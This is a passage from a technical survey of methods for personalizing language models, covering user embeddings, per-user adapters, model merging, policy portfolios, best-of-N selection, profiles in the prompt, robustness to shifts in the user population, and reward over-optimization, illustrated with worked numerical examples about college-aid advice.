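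The third experiment used PRISM, a dataset of real people's choices and self-descriptions. Both P-DPO and ordinary DPO received the self-descriptions, and P-DPO won 62% to 66% of comparisons, depending on the type of user vector. The test had only 76 examples from 20 users, so the differences between vector types could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o judged the responses while playing each user, and ties counted as wins for both sides. A version of P-DPO without self-descriptions won 51% on these examples, but 65% in a larger test with 256 turns from 70 users.

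P-DPO takes little storage and compute to run. A user vector with ten positions of 4,096 two-byte numbers takes 82 kilobytes, so a million users take 82 gigabytes. If each user's vector is instead a mixture of ten shared vectors, each user needs only ten numbers. Generating a response takes about as much compute as it would with ten more words in the prompt.

### An adapter for each user

A developer can change the model's weights for each user instead, but a separate copy of a model with seven billion parameters would take about 14 gigabytes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) stores a much smaller change. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

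W′ = W + s · B · A

Here s is a fixed scale, A has r rows, and B has r columns, where r is the adapter's rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so adapting two such matrices in each layer takes 4.19 million numbers, or 8.4 megabytes at two bytes each.

The storage needed for per-user adapters depends on the model and on which matrices the developer adapts. *SPRInG* (2026) reports that its rank-8 adapter takes about 6.2 megabytes at two bytes per number, or 12.33 megabytes at four, which is 6.2 or 12.3 terabytes for a million users. *User as Engram* (2026) gives a figure of 14.2 terabytes for a million per-user adapters. Its own method stores a hundred facts per user as small local edits to the model and takes about 100 gigabytes for the same number of users.

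A few terabytes fit on ordinary server drives, so storage rarely rules adapters out. Training is a larger burden. If each adapter took one minute on one GPU, a million would take 16,667 GPU-hours, and the developer would have to repeat the training for each new base model. Serving is also harder than storage. An 80-gigabyte GPU that already holds Llama 2 7B has room for fewer than 8,000 adapters of 8.4 megabytes, so the system must load most adapters only when their users send a message.

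In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for separate users and looked for directions of change that the adapters shared. They found that 32 directions, 0.8% of those available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in the adapters of users whose data was not used to find those directions. Storing a private adapter for every user would therefore duplicate much of the same information.

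Their alternative, LINEUP, keeps a bank of 32 small adapters that all users share. It uses the user's history to select candidates from the bank and the current prompt to choose which four to combine, then makes a final correction using eight numbers fitted to the user. The table compares LINEUP with simpler methods on LaMP, a benchmark built from people's past writing and ratings. All the methods start from a Llama 2 7B model already trained on the task.

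| Task and measure | No personalization | Retrieved history in the prompt | Adapter per user | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags, accuracy | 47.0% | 55.2% | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| News categories, accuracy | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Product ratings, average error | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| Headlines, word overlap | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Paper titles, word overlap | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
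| Rewritten tweets, word overlap | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

Private adapters beat retrieved history on five of the six tasks, though only barely on tweets. LaMP tests whether a model can reproduce what a person wrote or how they labelled something, which suits methods that train on examples of that person's writing or labels. It is less informative about which of two pieces of advice a student would prefer.

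LINEUP's eight numbers take 16 bytes per user, and its total storage for 1,024 users is 151 megabytes, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for private adapters. But the eight numbers add little accuracy. Without the final correction, accuracy on film tags falls only from 64.5% to 63.4%. If that simpler version also selects candidates at random instead of using the user's history, accuracy falls to 49.7%. The system therefore still needs each user's history or a stored summary of it, and the 16 bytes include neither.

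*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) makes a similar tradeoff. It replaces an adapter of 4.2 million numbers with a prefix of 32,000, about 130 times fewer. But it also caches a vector for each of the user's past records. For 1,000 records, this cache takes 8.2 megabytes, about as much as the adapter would have. Reading those records adds only about a millisecond to a response.

### Merging models trained on single preferences

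If preferences are combinations of a few known qualities, a developer can train one model for each quality and combine them on request. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, average the models' parameters:

θ = w_1 θ_1 + w_2 θ_2 + … + w_n θ_n

Here θ_i contains the parameters of the model trained for quality i, and the user's weights w_i sum to 1. The six qualities in the main experiment formed three opposing pairs, such as concise and thorough, so a user choosing one quality from each pair had eight possible combinations. Six training runs covered all eight. With ten pairs, 20 runs would cover 1,024 combinations. Adding two new styles, sassy and sarcastic, required training only two more models.

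The formula for the best policy suggests what the merged model ought to do. If each model is the best policy for its own reward, with the same β and reference model, then the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards is

π_w(y|x) ∝ π_1(y|x)^w_1 × … × π_n(y|x)^w_n

Averaging parameters gives approximately this result if the log probabilities change roughly linearly with the parameters, which is plausible when training has changed the models only slightly.

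In the earlier college example, the policy for a student who favours cost gives the financial-aid response 65% of the time, and the policy for a student who favours reputation gives it 3% of the time. Under the formula, the merged policy gives it 40% of the time when the cost model has three quarters of the weight, and 20% when the two models have equal weight, which is the same rate as the reference model. Merging can combine preferences for short answers and friendly ones, but opposing preferences cancel out.

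Jang and colleagues compared merged models with a single model that was trained on every combination of preferences and given the user's preferences in its prompt. Excluding ties, the merged models won 53% of comparisons when GPT-4 judged and 44% when 24 crowdworkers did. The human result deserves more weight because GPT-4 had also supplied the preference judgments used in training. A model given the preferences in its prompt but not trained on them won an average of 45% against all the other methods when people judged. Jang and colleagues take this as evidence that prompting is not enough, but their model was a 7-billion-parameter one from 2023, and current models follow such instructions much better.

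### A small set of policies for everyone

Many users with slightly different weights would be almost equally happy with the same policy. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, use this to find a small set, or portfolio, of policies that covers every possible weighting of d given rewards. For a user with weights w, the value of a policy is

J_w(π) = w_1 R_1(π) + … + w_d R_d(π) − f(π)

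R_i is the policy's average score on reward i, and f is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, such as the KL penalty. The portfolio must contain, for every w, at least one policy with

J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε) · opt_w − δ

where opt_w is the best value any policy could reach for that user (assumed not to be negative), and ε and δ are the permitted losses.

The PALM algorithm lays a grid over the possible weights and trains a new policy only where the existing ones may not be good enough. It can often rule out a training run in advance, because the best value for an average of two weightings is never more than the average of their best values. Suppose the best values are 2 for a student who cares only about cost and 2 for one who cares only about reputation. A student who weighs them equally can then get at most 2. If an existing policy already gives that student 1.9, training another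 could add at most 0.1. A final step removes redundant policies from the portfolio.

The guarantee depends on two settings between 0 and 1, μ and a, which control how fine the grid is. PALM ensures that

ε ≤ 2μ and δ ≤ 3daR + 2μF

with a portfolio of at most

d · (2 + (6/μ) · ln(1/a))^(d−1)

policies. R is the largest total reward a policy can earn, counting negative scores as positive, and F is the largest penalty. With three rewards, μ at 0.1 and a at 0.01, the permitted loss is 20% plus δ, and the limit is more than 230,000 policies. The limit is a worst case. In the experiments, the largest portfolios held three to six.

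| Task | Rewards | Points in the grid | Policies trained or configured | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

Evenly spaced reward weights can make some models in a small portfolio redundant. Kim and colleagues asked models trained for safety whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The model with equal weights gave almost the same answer as a model with all its weight on one reward. PALM picked weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, which gave a noticeably different answer.

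With a portfolio, the system only has to record which policy each user gets. But the guarantee covers only preferences that are weighted mixtures of the chosen rewards. If none of those rewards measures whether a response considers cost, the portfolio may not contain a policy that suits the student who needs financial aid. The guarantee also applies only to averages over prompts, so a policy that is nearly the best for a student overall can still give her poor advice about college.

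### Choosing among finished responses

Best-of-N leaves the policy as it is. The system generates N responses to the same prompt, scores each with a personal reward model and shows the user the highest-scoring one:

y* = the response y_i, out of y_1, …, y_N, with the highest r(x, y_i, u)

If the policy writes the financial-aid response 20% of the time, the chance that N responses include at least one is 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for four responses and 97% for 16. The student benefits only if the reward model scores a financial-aid response highest. The method cannot find a response that the policy never writes.

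Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, measured how much a perfect selector could gain by picking the best of 64 responses to each prompt. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the responses from prompts that included the user's history or profile, on nine datasets of headlines, titles, tweets, long answers and explanations of recommendations. They scored each response by how much wording it shared with a reference text for that user, and the possible gain was the difference between the best response's score and that of a single response.

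They then used four general reward models to choose among the responses. The best one captured 23% of the possible gain on explanations of Amazon recommendations, 2% to 11% on five other datasets, and none on the three datasets of long answers. The reward models' input also included the user's profile. On several datasets, adding more responses made their choices worse, because each one was another chance to pick a generally appealing response that differed from the reference.

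Ma and colleagues trained a much smaller ranking model, with 2.8 million parameters, that beat all four general reward models on every dataset. It takes three vectors that the language model has already computed, one each for the prompt, the profile and the response, and predicts how much wording the response shares with the reference. A larger version achieved 12% to 66% of the possible gain, compared with 22% to 70% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained separately on each dataset.

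Most of this improvement probably doesn't come from personalization. When Ma and colleagues gave each user another user's fitted parameters or examples on the three recommendation datasets, the average result changed by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1, both for their own ranker and for VPL, PAL, PReF and LoRe. By comparison, their ranker beat the best general reward model on Amazon by 0.048. The rankers seem to have learned what the reference texts in a dataset usually look like. Every response came from a prompt that already contained the user's profile, so a personal score may have had little to add. The 23% therefore shows that general reward models predict these references poorly, but it doesn't measure how much a better model of each user would gain.

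Generating many responses and scoring them both add delay. On one GPU, generating 64 short responses took 0.65 seconds, and generating 64 long ones took about 11 seconds. An 8-billion-parameter reward model took 2.4 seconds on average to score 64 responses. The small ranker takes 0.1 milliseconds if it can reuse the language model's vectors, but the current version recomputes them, which adds 0.13 seconds.

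### Steering each word

Reward-guided decoding applies the scores before a response is complete. At each step, the language model gives every possible next token v a probability. The system adjusts it according to how promising the response would be with that token added:

score(v) = ln π₀(v | x, y_so far) + V(x, y_so far + v, u)/β

V estimates the reward that the finished response will receive. The system then picks the token with the highest score, or turns the scores back into probabilities and samples from them. With a perfect V, sampling would reproduce the best policy for that user without any change to the weights.

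Suppose the assistant has written "Start by comparing", and the model gives "costs" a 20% probability of coming next and "rankings" 60%. If V is 2 for "costs" and 1 for "rankings", and β is 0.5, the adjustment multiplies the odds of "costs" relative to "rankings" by 7.4. This takes "costs" from a third as likely as "rankings" to about two and a half times as likely.

Estimating V is the hard part because most reward models were trained on complete responses, and a half-finished sentence may give little indication of how the answer will end. Scoring many candidate tokens is also slow. A 300-token response with ten candidates at each step needs 3,000 scores, which would take almost two minutes at the 37 milliseconds that Ma and colleagues measured for scoring one complete response with a large reward model. A system that reuses earlier computation can be much faster.

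Ma and colleagues steer the language model as it writes instead of scoring candidate responses one by one. They calculate which change in the model's internal state would raise their ranker's score fastest, convert that direction into a bonus or penalty for every token, and add it to the model's own scores. They do this only when the model is uncertain about the next token, which happened at 4% to 39% of steps. On short texts and long answers, this worked about as well as choosing the best of two to four responses and took little more computation than writing one. It did worse than a single ordinary response on headlines but better than the best of 64 on tweets. How steering compares with simply showing the model examples of what the user likes needs to be tested.

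### Putting the user in the prompt

In-context personalization adds text about the user to the prompt, so it needs no training or reward model. The simplest form is an instruction from the user, such as "I can't take out loans, so always tell me about grants." The system can also supply this text itself. Liu and colleagues distinguish summaries of the user, which are short but can lose details, from retrieved records, which keep the details but may be irrelevant to the question.

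A retrieval system saves a user's past messages or ratings, compares each new prompt with them, and adds the closest matches to the prompt. BM25, a common comparison method, counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. Other methods compare embeddings, which can match texts that use different words for the same thing. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the prompts for short texts included three records from each user's history, which often had dozens.

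The records closest to a question are not always the most useful for answering it. When the student asks how to choose a college, a search may return her old questions about campus sports and miss the message in which she asked how to live on a small budget. Liu and colleagues describe systems that address this problem directly by training the retriever on whether a record improved the answer, but this requires a way to measure improvement.

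Systems with memory must decide what to save. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have memory features that carry information from one conversation into later ones. One research design that Liu and colleagues describe keeps separate stores for the current task, recent information and lasting knowledge about the user. Another saves pairs of mistakes and corrections, so that a complaint about one answer can improve a later one. Saved entries can go out of date or reveal something private.

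A 500-token user profile stored as text takes up about 2 kilobytes, so profiles for a million users take up about 2 gigabytes. But the model has to process a user's profile with every message. If each user sent ten messages a day, the profiles would add five billion tokens to process daily, unless the system stored the results and reused them.

A profile in the prompt may also have too little or too much effect. CoS, another method in the survey by Liu and colleagues, runs the model with and without the profile, compares the probabilities for the next token, and amplifies the difference. A developer can then adjust the profile's influence without changing its wording, but must run the model twice for each response.

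### Choosing a method

| Method | Stored for each user | Extra work for each response |
|---|---|---|
| P-DPO | About 82 KB for a full vector, or a few numbers for a mixture | A few more token positions |
| Adapter per user | About 6 to 8 MB at rank 8 | Loading the adapter |
| Merged models | One weight per quality | Combining the parameters, unless the merged model is already loaded |
| Portfolio | The number of the chosen policy | None |
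| Best-of-N | The user's part of the reward model | Writing and scoring N responses |
| Reward-guided decoding | The user's part of the reward model | Scoring possible next tokens |
| Text in the prompt | A few KB for a profile, more for a full history | Reading the text, and searching if the system retrieves records |

For most assistants, it is sensible to start by putting a written profile of the user in the prompt. This works with models whose weights the developer cannot change, takes effect immediately, and lets users read and correct what the system has recorded. The experiments in which prompting did worse than training used small models that are now old, so developers should test a current model with a good profile before training anything.

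Training becomes more attractive when users' choices reveal preferences that are hard to put into words. If thousands of users have each made a few dozen choices, P-DPO can train one model on all of them. A private adapter makes more sense for someone who has written a lot and wants the assistant to match their style, unless shared components achieve the same result with fewer resources.

A portfolio suits a product when its users' preferences differ on a few qualities of a response that the developer can already measure, such as length and formality. Users can then pick from a handful of tested versions, so the system does not have to infer their preferences. Merging allows finer adjustments, but each mixture is a new model that may be untested.

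Best-of-N is easy to add to an existing system and worth the delay when a single answer matters, such as a cover letter. A small N or guided decoding is more practical for live conversation. Both methods depend entirely on the reward model, so the developer should first swap users' information, as in the earlier tests, and check whether the highest-scoring response changes. If it doesn't, generating more responses may still improve the answers, but it will not make them more personal.

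## Serving users and prompts that the training data lacked

A reward model trained on pooled choices depends on the mix of users who made them. A personalized system depends less on that mix, but it estimates each user's preferences from a few choices, on a few topics, between responses that an earlier model wrote. Changes in the users, prompts or responses therefore cause different errors in the two systems.

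### When the mix of users changes

In the college example, omitting the Pell Grant has a utility of 1 for a high-income user and 0 for a low-income user, while including it has a utility of 0.9 and 1. If the company signs contracts with public schools and the share of low-income users rises from 20% to 50%, the average utility of omission becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50, and that of inclusion becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. Giving each user the answer they prefer still yields 1.00.

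A pooled model trained on the old users still ranks omission first, so the utility of its top answer drops from 0.80 to 0.50. Retraining it on the new users would not fully solve the problem, because they are evenly split between the two responses and the model would score both equally.

Suppose a personalized system misclassifies the income of a fraction e of users in each group. A misclassified high-income user sees the grant information and loses 0.1, while a misclassified low-income user doesn't see it and loses 1. The average loss is e × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.28e in the original population and e × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.55e in the new one.

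| | 20% low-income | 50% low-income |
|---|---|---|
| Omit for everyone | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Include for everyone | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Personalize without errors | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Personalize with error rate e | 1 − 0.28e | 1 − 0.55e |
| Personalization beats the best single answer if e is below | 0.08/0.28 = 29% | 0.05/0.55 = 9% |

Before the shift, a personalized system that misreads 15% of users has a utility of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for giving everyone the same answer. After the shift, the system's utility falls to 0.92 and the shared answer's rises to 0.95. The system must now misread fewer users to beat the shared answer, because that answer has improved and the more harmful mistake has become more common. The system still does far better than the old pooled ranking, so whether personalization handles the shift well depends on what it is compared with.

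These limits assume equal error rates in the two groups. If the system misreads a fraction e_H of high-income users and e_L of low-income users, personalization wins after the shift only when

0.05 · e_H + 0.5 · e_L < 0.05

Errors about low-income users count ten times as much as errors about other users. A system that is wrong about a tenth of low-income users cannot beat the shared answer, however well it does with everyone else.

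A personalized system can also go wrong by using an outdated assumption about the population. In the earlier single-question example, 80% of low-income users and 30% of high-income users chose an answer about part-time work over one about study abroad. A user who chose study abroad had a 7% chance of being low-income, and omitting the grant is worthwhile when that chance is below 9%. After the shift, the chance is 22%. A system that still assumes 20% of users are low-income keeps omitting the grant for users who choose study abroad, which lowers average utility to 0.885, below the shared answer's 0.95.

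The developer can detect this shift without asking anyone about income, because the share of users who choose the answer about work rises from 40% to 55%. If each group still chooses as it did before, the fraction of users who are low-income is (s − 0.3)/0.5, where s is the share who choose that answer. This gives 50% here.

### When the questions change

Users collectively ask about many more topics than any one user does. A question about a diagnosis may therefore resemble the data used to train the shared part of a reward model but not the data used to fit the part that represents a particular person.

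Suppose 60% of users who like short recipes want a detailed answer about a diagnosis, as do most other users. A pooled model that gives detailed medical answers is right for 60% of the users who like short recipes. A personalized system that uses their recipe preference to predict that they want short medical answers is right for only 40%.

A pooled reward model does worse when prompts shift from subjects users agree on to more divisive ones. If most training prompts are factual questions, the model can look accurate because nearly everyone prefers the correct answer. When the same people start asking for advice, it cannot score a response differently for each user.

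A cautious system applies only part of what it has learned about a user to a new topic. In the earlier one-weight example, five consistent choices gave an estimate of 1.18 and a 76% prediction. If users' weights on the old and new topics have a correlation of 0.5, the best guess for the new topic's weight is roughly half as large, which gives a prediction of 64%. With no correlation, the prediction is 50%. Estimating the correlation requires choices on both topics from the same training users.

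### Fitting the system to a new user

The simplest way to serve a new user is to start from the average user. A reward model with shared features can use the average weights, and P-DPO can use its generic embedding. Few-shot adaptation then adjusts this starting point with the user's first few choices.

The average of users' weights is the best starting estimate if the system never adapts, but a different start may be better if it does. Suppose half of all users have a true weight of 0 on some feature and the other half have a weight of 1. One round of adaptation moves the estimate 80% of the way to the truth for users at 0, but only 20% for users at 1, whose choices are less informative. From a start of 0.5, the estimates end at 0.1 and 0.6, with an average squared error of 0.085. From a start of 0.94, they end at 0.19 and 0.95, and the error is 0.019. Meta-learning searches for this kind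 of starting point by running the adaptation on the training users.

Meta Reward Modeling, which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce in *One Adapts to Any*, applies this idea to a reward model with shared features and personal weights. It divides each training user's choices into a support set, which stands in for a new user's adaptation data, and a query set, which tests the result. Training then alternates between two levels:

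inner: w_u = w₀ − a · ∇L_u(w₀; support set)

outer: w₀ ← w₀ − b · ∇ Σ_u c_u · L_u(w_u; query set)

Here L_u is the Bradley–Terry loss on user u's choices, and a and b are step sizes. The inner level fits the weights to one user, starting from w₀. The outer level changes w₀ so that the fitted weights better predict the user's other choices, and it updates the shared features in the same way. Adapting to a new user requires only the inner step.

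The factor c_u gives more weight to users whom the system still predicts badly after adapting:

c_u = σ((L_u − τ)/γ)

The threshold τ separates the harder half of the users in each batch from the easier half, and γ sets how sharply the weight changes around it. If γ is 0.5, as in the main experiments, and τ is 0.7, a user with a loss of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.60 and a user with a loss of 0.5 gets 0.40.

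Cai and colleagues tested the method on PRISM and the Reddit summaries, leaving half the users out of training. The table shows accuracy for the users left out. The Reddit columns differ in how many choices each training user supplied.

| Reward model | PRISM | Summaries, 100 choices | Summaries, 150 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
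| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older base model | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer base model | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

Most of the other methods used the older base model, so that row is the fairer comparison. It shows a lead of 0.7 to 1.3 points over the pooled model. Among the other methods, LoRe scored a point below the pooled model on PRISM, although Bose and colleagues had reported a ten-point lead for it on the same dataset. With so few choices per person, identifying the user did not improve most methods' results.

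Removing the meta-learning from Meta Reward Modeling lowered its accuracy on PRISM from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the pooled model, so fitting weights to each user reduced accuracy without a good starting point. Removing the extra weight on hard-to-fit users lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points overall and 0.7 points for the worst-served tenth of users, whose accuracy was 37.9% with the full method.

That 37.9% may be mostly luck, even though it is below the 50% expected from guessing. If every user had a true accuracy of 65% and ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would still score about 37%. Concentrating on the hardest tenth of users gave lower accuracy, even for the worst-served users, than concentrating on the hardest half. Some users may be hard to fit because their choices are inconsistent, so the model would learn little from extra emphasis on them.

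These tests measured only how well the reward model predicts choices, not whether users liked the resulting text. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) applies meta-learning directly to the language model. The method, few-shot preference optimization, puts some of a user's choices in the prompt and trains the model to favour the response that the same user chose on another question. After training on many users, the model can adapt to a new one from the examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. In an extended version, the model writes a description of the user before it answers.

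The training users were all simulated. For general questions, Singh and colleagues created 1,500 personas that varied in age, location and gender. A language model often lacked the information to choose consistently on a persona's behalf, picking a vegan recipe for one question and a steakhouse for another, so the researchers had it add the missing detail to the persona. On repeated labelling, the entropy of its choices fell from 0.64 to 0.13 (random choices would give 0.69). They also asked for responses written from different viewpoints, so that the choices revealed more about each persona.

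On simulated users and questions held out of training, the extended version's answers beat the original model's 90.3% of the time. Answers produced with the user's true persona in the prompt won 90.9% of the time, and those produced after ordinary preference training won 72.4%. More than half of the extended version's improvement over 50% therefore did not require personalization.

The researchers then recruited 50 people for an 11-question test. Participants first chose between pairs of responses, and the system used these choices to personalize later answers. Participants preferred the personalized answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied responses 72% of the time. Training on simulated users can therefore help real ones. But the study did not compare the personalized answers with those of a model given ordinary preference training, so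 part of the 68% may reflect generally better answers rather than personalization. The population shift was also mild, because the researchers balanced participants by gender and continent, two of the traits used to build the personas.

Meta-learning cannot fill every gap in the training data. If no training user's choices revealed a preference for warmth, as in Kang's diversity condition, the model may not have learned a feature for warmth that a new user's weight could act on.

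### Training for the worst case

A developer who expects the users to change can train one policy to do acceptably across a range of possible populations. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do this for known groups. Their policy π minimizes the loss of whichever group it serves worst:

min over π of [ max over g of L(π; D_g) ]

Here D_g contains the choices of group g, and L is the loss from DPO or a similar method. Training keeps a weight for each group, multiplies it by exp(η × the group's loss), and rescales the weights to sum to one. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.3, an η of 1 changes the weights to 65% and 35%. The next policy update then counts the group with the higher loss almost twice as heavily as the other.

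Minimizing the largest group loss protects against changes in the groups' relative sizes. The loss for any mixture of groups is a weighted average of their separate losses, so it can't exceed the largest one. This guarantee doesn't extend to a group missing from training. The method also puts the group's name in the prompt so that the policy can answer each group differently, but this requires identifying each user's group.

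Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each country, they treated the most popular answer as the preferred response and a random other answer as the rejected one. Robust training improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. It gave more weight to two countries whose answers the model had predicted poorly before preference training. Because the test used only each country's most popular answer as the preferred response, it did not measure how the method handles disagreement within a country.

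In simulations where the groups differed only in size, weighting each choice by the inverse of its group's size did almost as well. Ramesh and colleagues also report no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

They acknowledge that focusing on the worst case can lower average performance. In the college example, the robust policy, which does best for the worst-off group, includes the grant 91% of the time and has an average utility of 0.91 whatever the mix of users. Always including the grant gives an average of 0.9 + 0.1p, where p is the fraction of users who are low-income. The robust policy is at most 0.01 better, when no users are low-income, and is 0.04 worse when half are.

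Developers often don't have group labels. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, instead protect against every dataset within a set distance of the training data:

min over π of [ max over P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of the average DPO loss under P ]

P₀ is the distribution of the training data, P is a distribution that might occur in use, and the radius ρ limits how far P can be from P₀. Xu et al. (NeurIPS 2025) developed two versions, which measure this distance differently.

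The KL version changes how often existing examples occur. In practice, it gives each example a weight proportional to exp(loss/τ), where τ is now a temperature that sets how strongly the weights respond to the loss. In the first college example, the two possible choices have losses of 0.31 and 1.31, so with τ at 1, the less expected choice gets 73% of the weight. A high loss may come from a minority preference or a careless click, and the method treats both the same way. It also cannot protect users whose preferences never appear in the data, because reweighting cannot create new examples.

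The Wasserstein version measures how far examples would have to move to turn one dataset into another, so it also covers examples that are slightly different from those in training. Its practical algorithm adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

ρ × √(average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the example)

The penalty is large when a small change to an example would sharply raise the loss. It favours policies that behave similarly on similar examples, but it helps little when new users want something entirely different.

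The radius is hard to choose. In the college example, covering a rise in the low-income share from 20% to 50% takes a KL radius of 0.22, which also covers a fall to zero. A developer who maximized worst-case average utility within that radius would again get the 91% policy, which guards against both changes. A developer who knew that the share could only rise could justify always including the grant, which would give an average utility of 0.95 after the shift.

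To test their methods, Xu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on simulated preferences that put 90% of the weight on expressing fear and 10% on anger, then gave anger more weight in the evaluation. Ordinary DPO did best when the evaluation weights matched the training weights, but its performance fell much more as the weights diverged, while both robust versions stayed fairly stable.

A larger experiment used Llama models trained on preferences from a reward model and evaluated on general benchmarks. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the KL version raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to between 0.72 and 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to between 0.22 and 0.24, but the multistep reasoning score fell from 0.44 to between 0.34 and 0.36. The gains may show that robust training did less damage to general ability, but they provide little evidence about new users' tastes,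 because these benchmarks have correct answers or checkable instructions.

Robust training may also need more data. With n preference choices, the proven upper bound on the error in the policy's parameters shrinks as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could remove this difference.

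### Hedging or asking

Robust training is meant to make a model work acceptably across the range of preferences a user might have. Personalization involves inferring a particular user's preferences, which can produce better answers but may produce worse ones if the inference is wrong. A system can combine the two by giving robust answers until it has enough evidence about the user to personalize them.

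Suppose the developer knows only that between 20% and 50% of users are low-income. After a user chooses study abroad, the chance that the user is low-income is between 7% and 22%. A cautious system includes the grant because the upper end is above 9%. If the user then makes another choice that is equally strong evidence of a high income, the upper end falls to 7.5%, and the system can leave the grant out.

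After the shift, when half of users have low incomes, asking both of these indirect questions raises average utility only from 0.95 to 0.954. Asking users directly whether they want information about need-based aid would raise it to 0.989 if 2% of each group gave the wrong answer.

Direct questions work when the developer knows how users' preferences differ. Otherwise, the system has to search for informative comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues choose the comparisons they expect to reveal the most about a new user's weights. *T-POP* (2025), which learns a user's reward from feedback during use, also favours responses for which its estimate of the user's preferences is most uncertain. In the paper's tests, the method tolerated moderate errors in the feedback, but its performance fell sharply once more than half of the labels were noise.

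A robust policy makes sense for a first message, when the system knows nothing about the user, or for a user who declines to answer questions. Once the system can ask a reliable question, continuing to use the robust policy needlessly lowers utility.

### When optimization outruns the preference data

Even if the users and prompts stay the same, training can move the policy towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. Over-optimization occurs when raising the score makes the responses worse.

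Suppose a student has chosen answers about cost over answers about reputation, so the system gives cost a weight of 1 and reputation a weight of 0. The original financial-aid response had a cost feature of 2. A new response containing only a price list might have a cost feature of 5, so the system would score it well above the original. The student never compared such a list with a balanced answer about cost, so her choices give no evidence that she would prefer the balanced answer.

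A pooled reward model is trained on much more data, but optimizing it can hurt a minority from the start. In the grant example, it scores omitting the grant 1.39 higher than including it. If the reference model includes the grant half the time, optimization lowers this to 20% when β is 1 and 6% when β is 0.5. Every further step of optimization makes the assistant worse for low-income users, even when the reward model predicts the population's choices perfectly.

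*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied the effect of data size by using a large reward model in place of human judgement and training smaller ones on its choices. More data led to better responses and less over-optimization, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. No ordinary user would supply that many comparisons, but the figure applies to training a whole reward model, and most personal reward models fit only a small part to each user.

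Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a formula for how much improvement M comparisons can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The policy's average gain over the reference model cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence from the reference model, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When p is low, comparisons on one prompt provide little information about other prompts.

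The formula takes the smaller of two limits. A policy that stays very close to the reference model can't improve much, however good the data. Beyond a divergence of ln(1 + 2pM), the data sets the limit, so moving further from the reference model brings no guaranteed benefit and risks over-optimization.

| Comparisons | Fraction relevant (p) | Divergence at which the data become the limit | Largest possible gain |
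|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 3.0 | 2.5σ |
| 10 | 10% | 1.1 | 1.5σ |
| 10 | 1% | 0.2 | 0.6σ |
| 10,000 | 10% | 7.6 | 3.9σ |

Ten relevant choices could in principle support a useful amount of optimization, but ten on unrelated subjects support very little. Prompt shift therefore also makes over-optimization more likely.

Aouad and colleagues checked the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results for smaller reward models. None of these experiments involved individual users. The formula also assumes that a comparison gives information only about the responses being compared, whereas a personal reward model with good shared features can learn about many responses from one comparison. The formula may therefore underestimate how well personalization can work.

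Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, provide more direct evidence. They used best-of-N with up to 30 responses to each prompt and measured how much wording the chosen response shared with what the user had actually written. They compared a pooled reward model with separate models that each learned from one user's history. If the correlation between a reward model's scores and the true rewards is r, the average true reward of the chosen response is approximately

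μ + r · σ · c · √(ln N)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the true rewards, c is a constant, and N is the number of responses. A positive correlation means that more responses help. At zero, picking by score is no better than picking at random, and below zero, every extra response makes the result worse.

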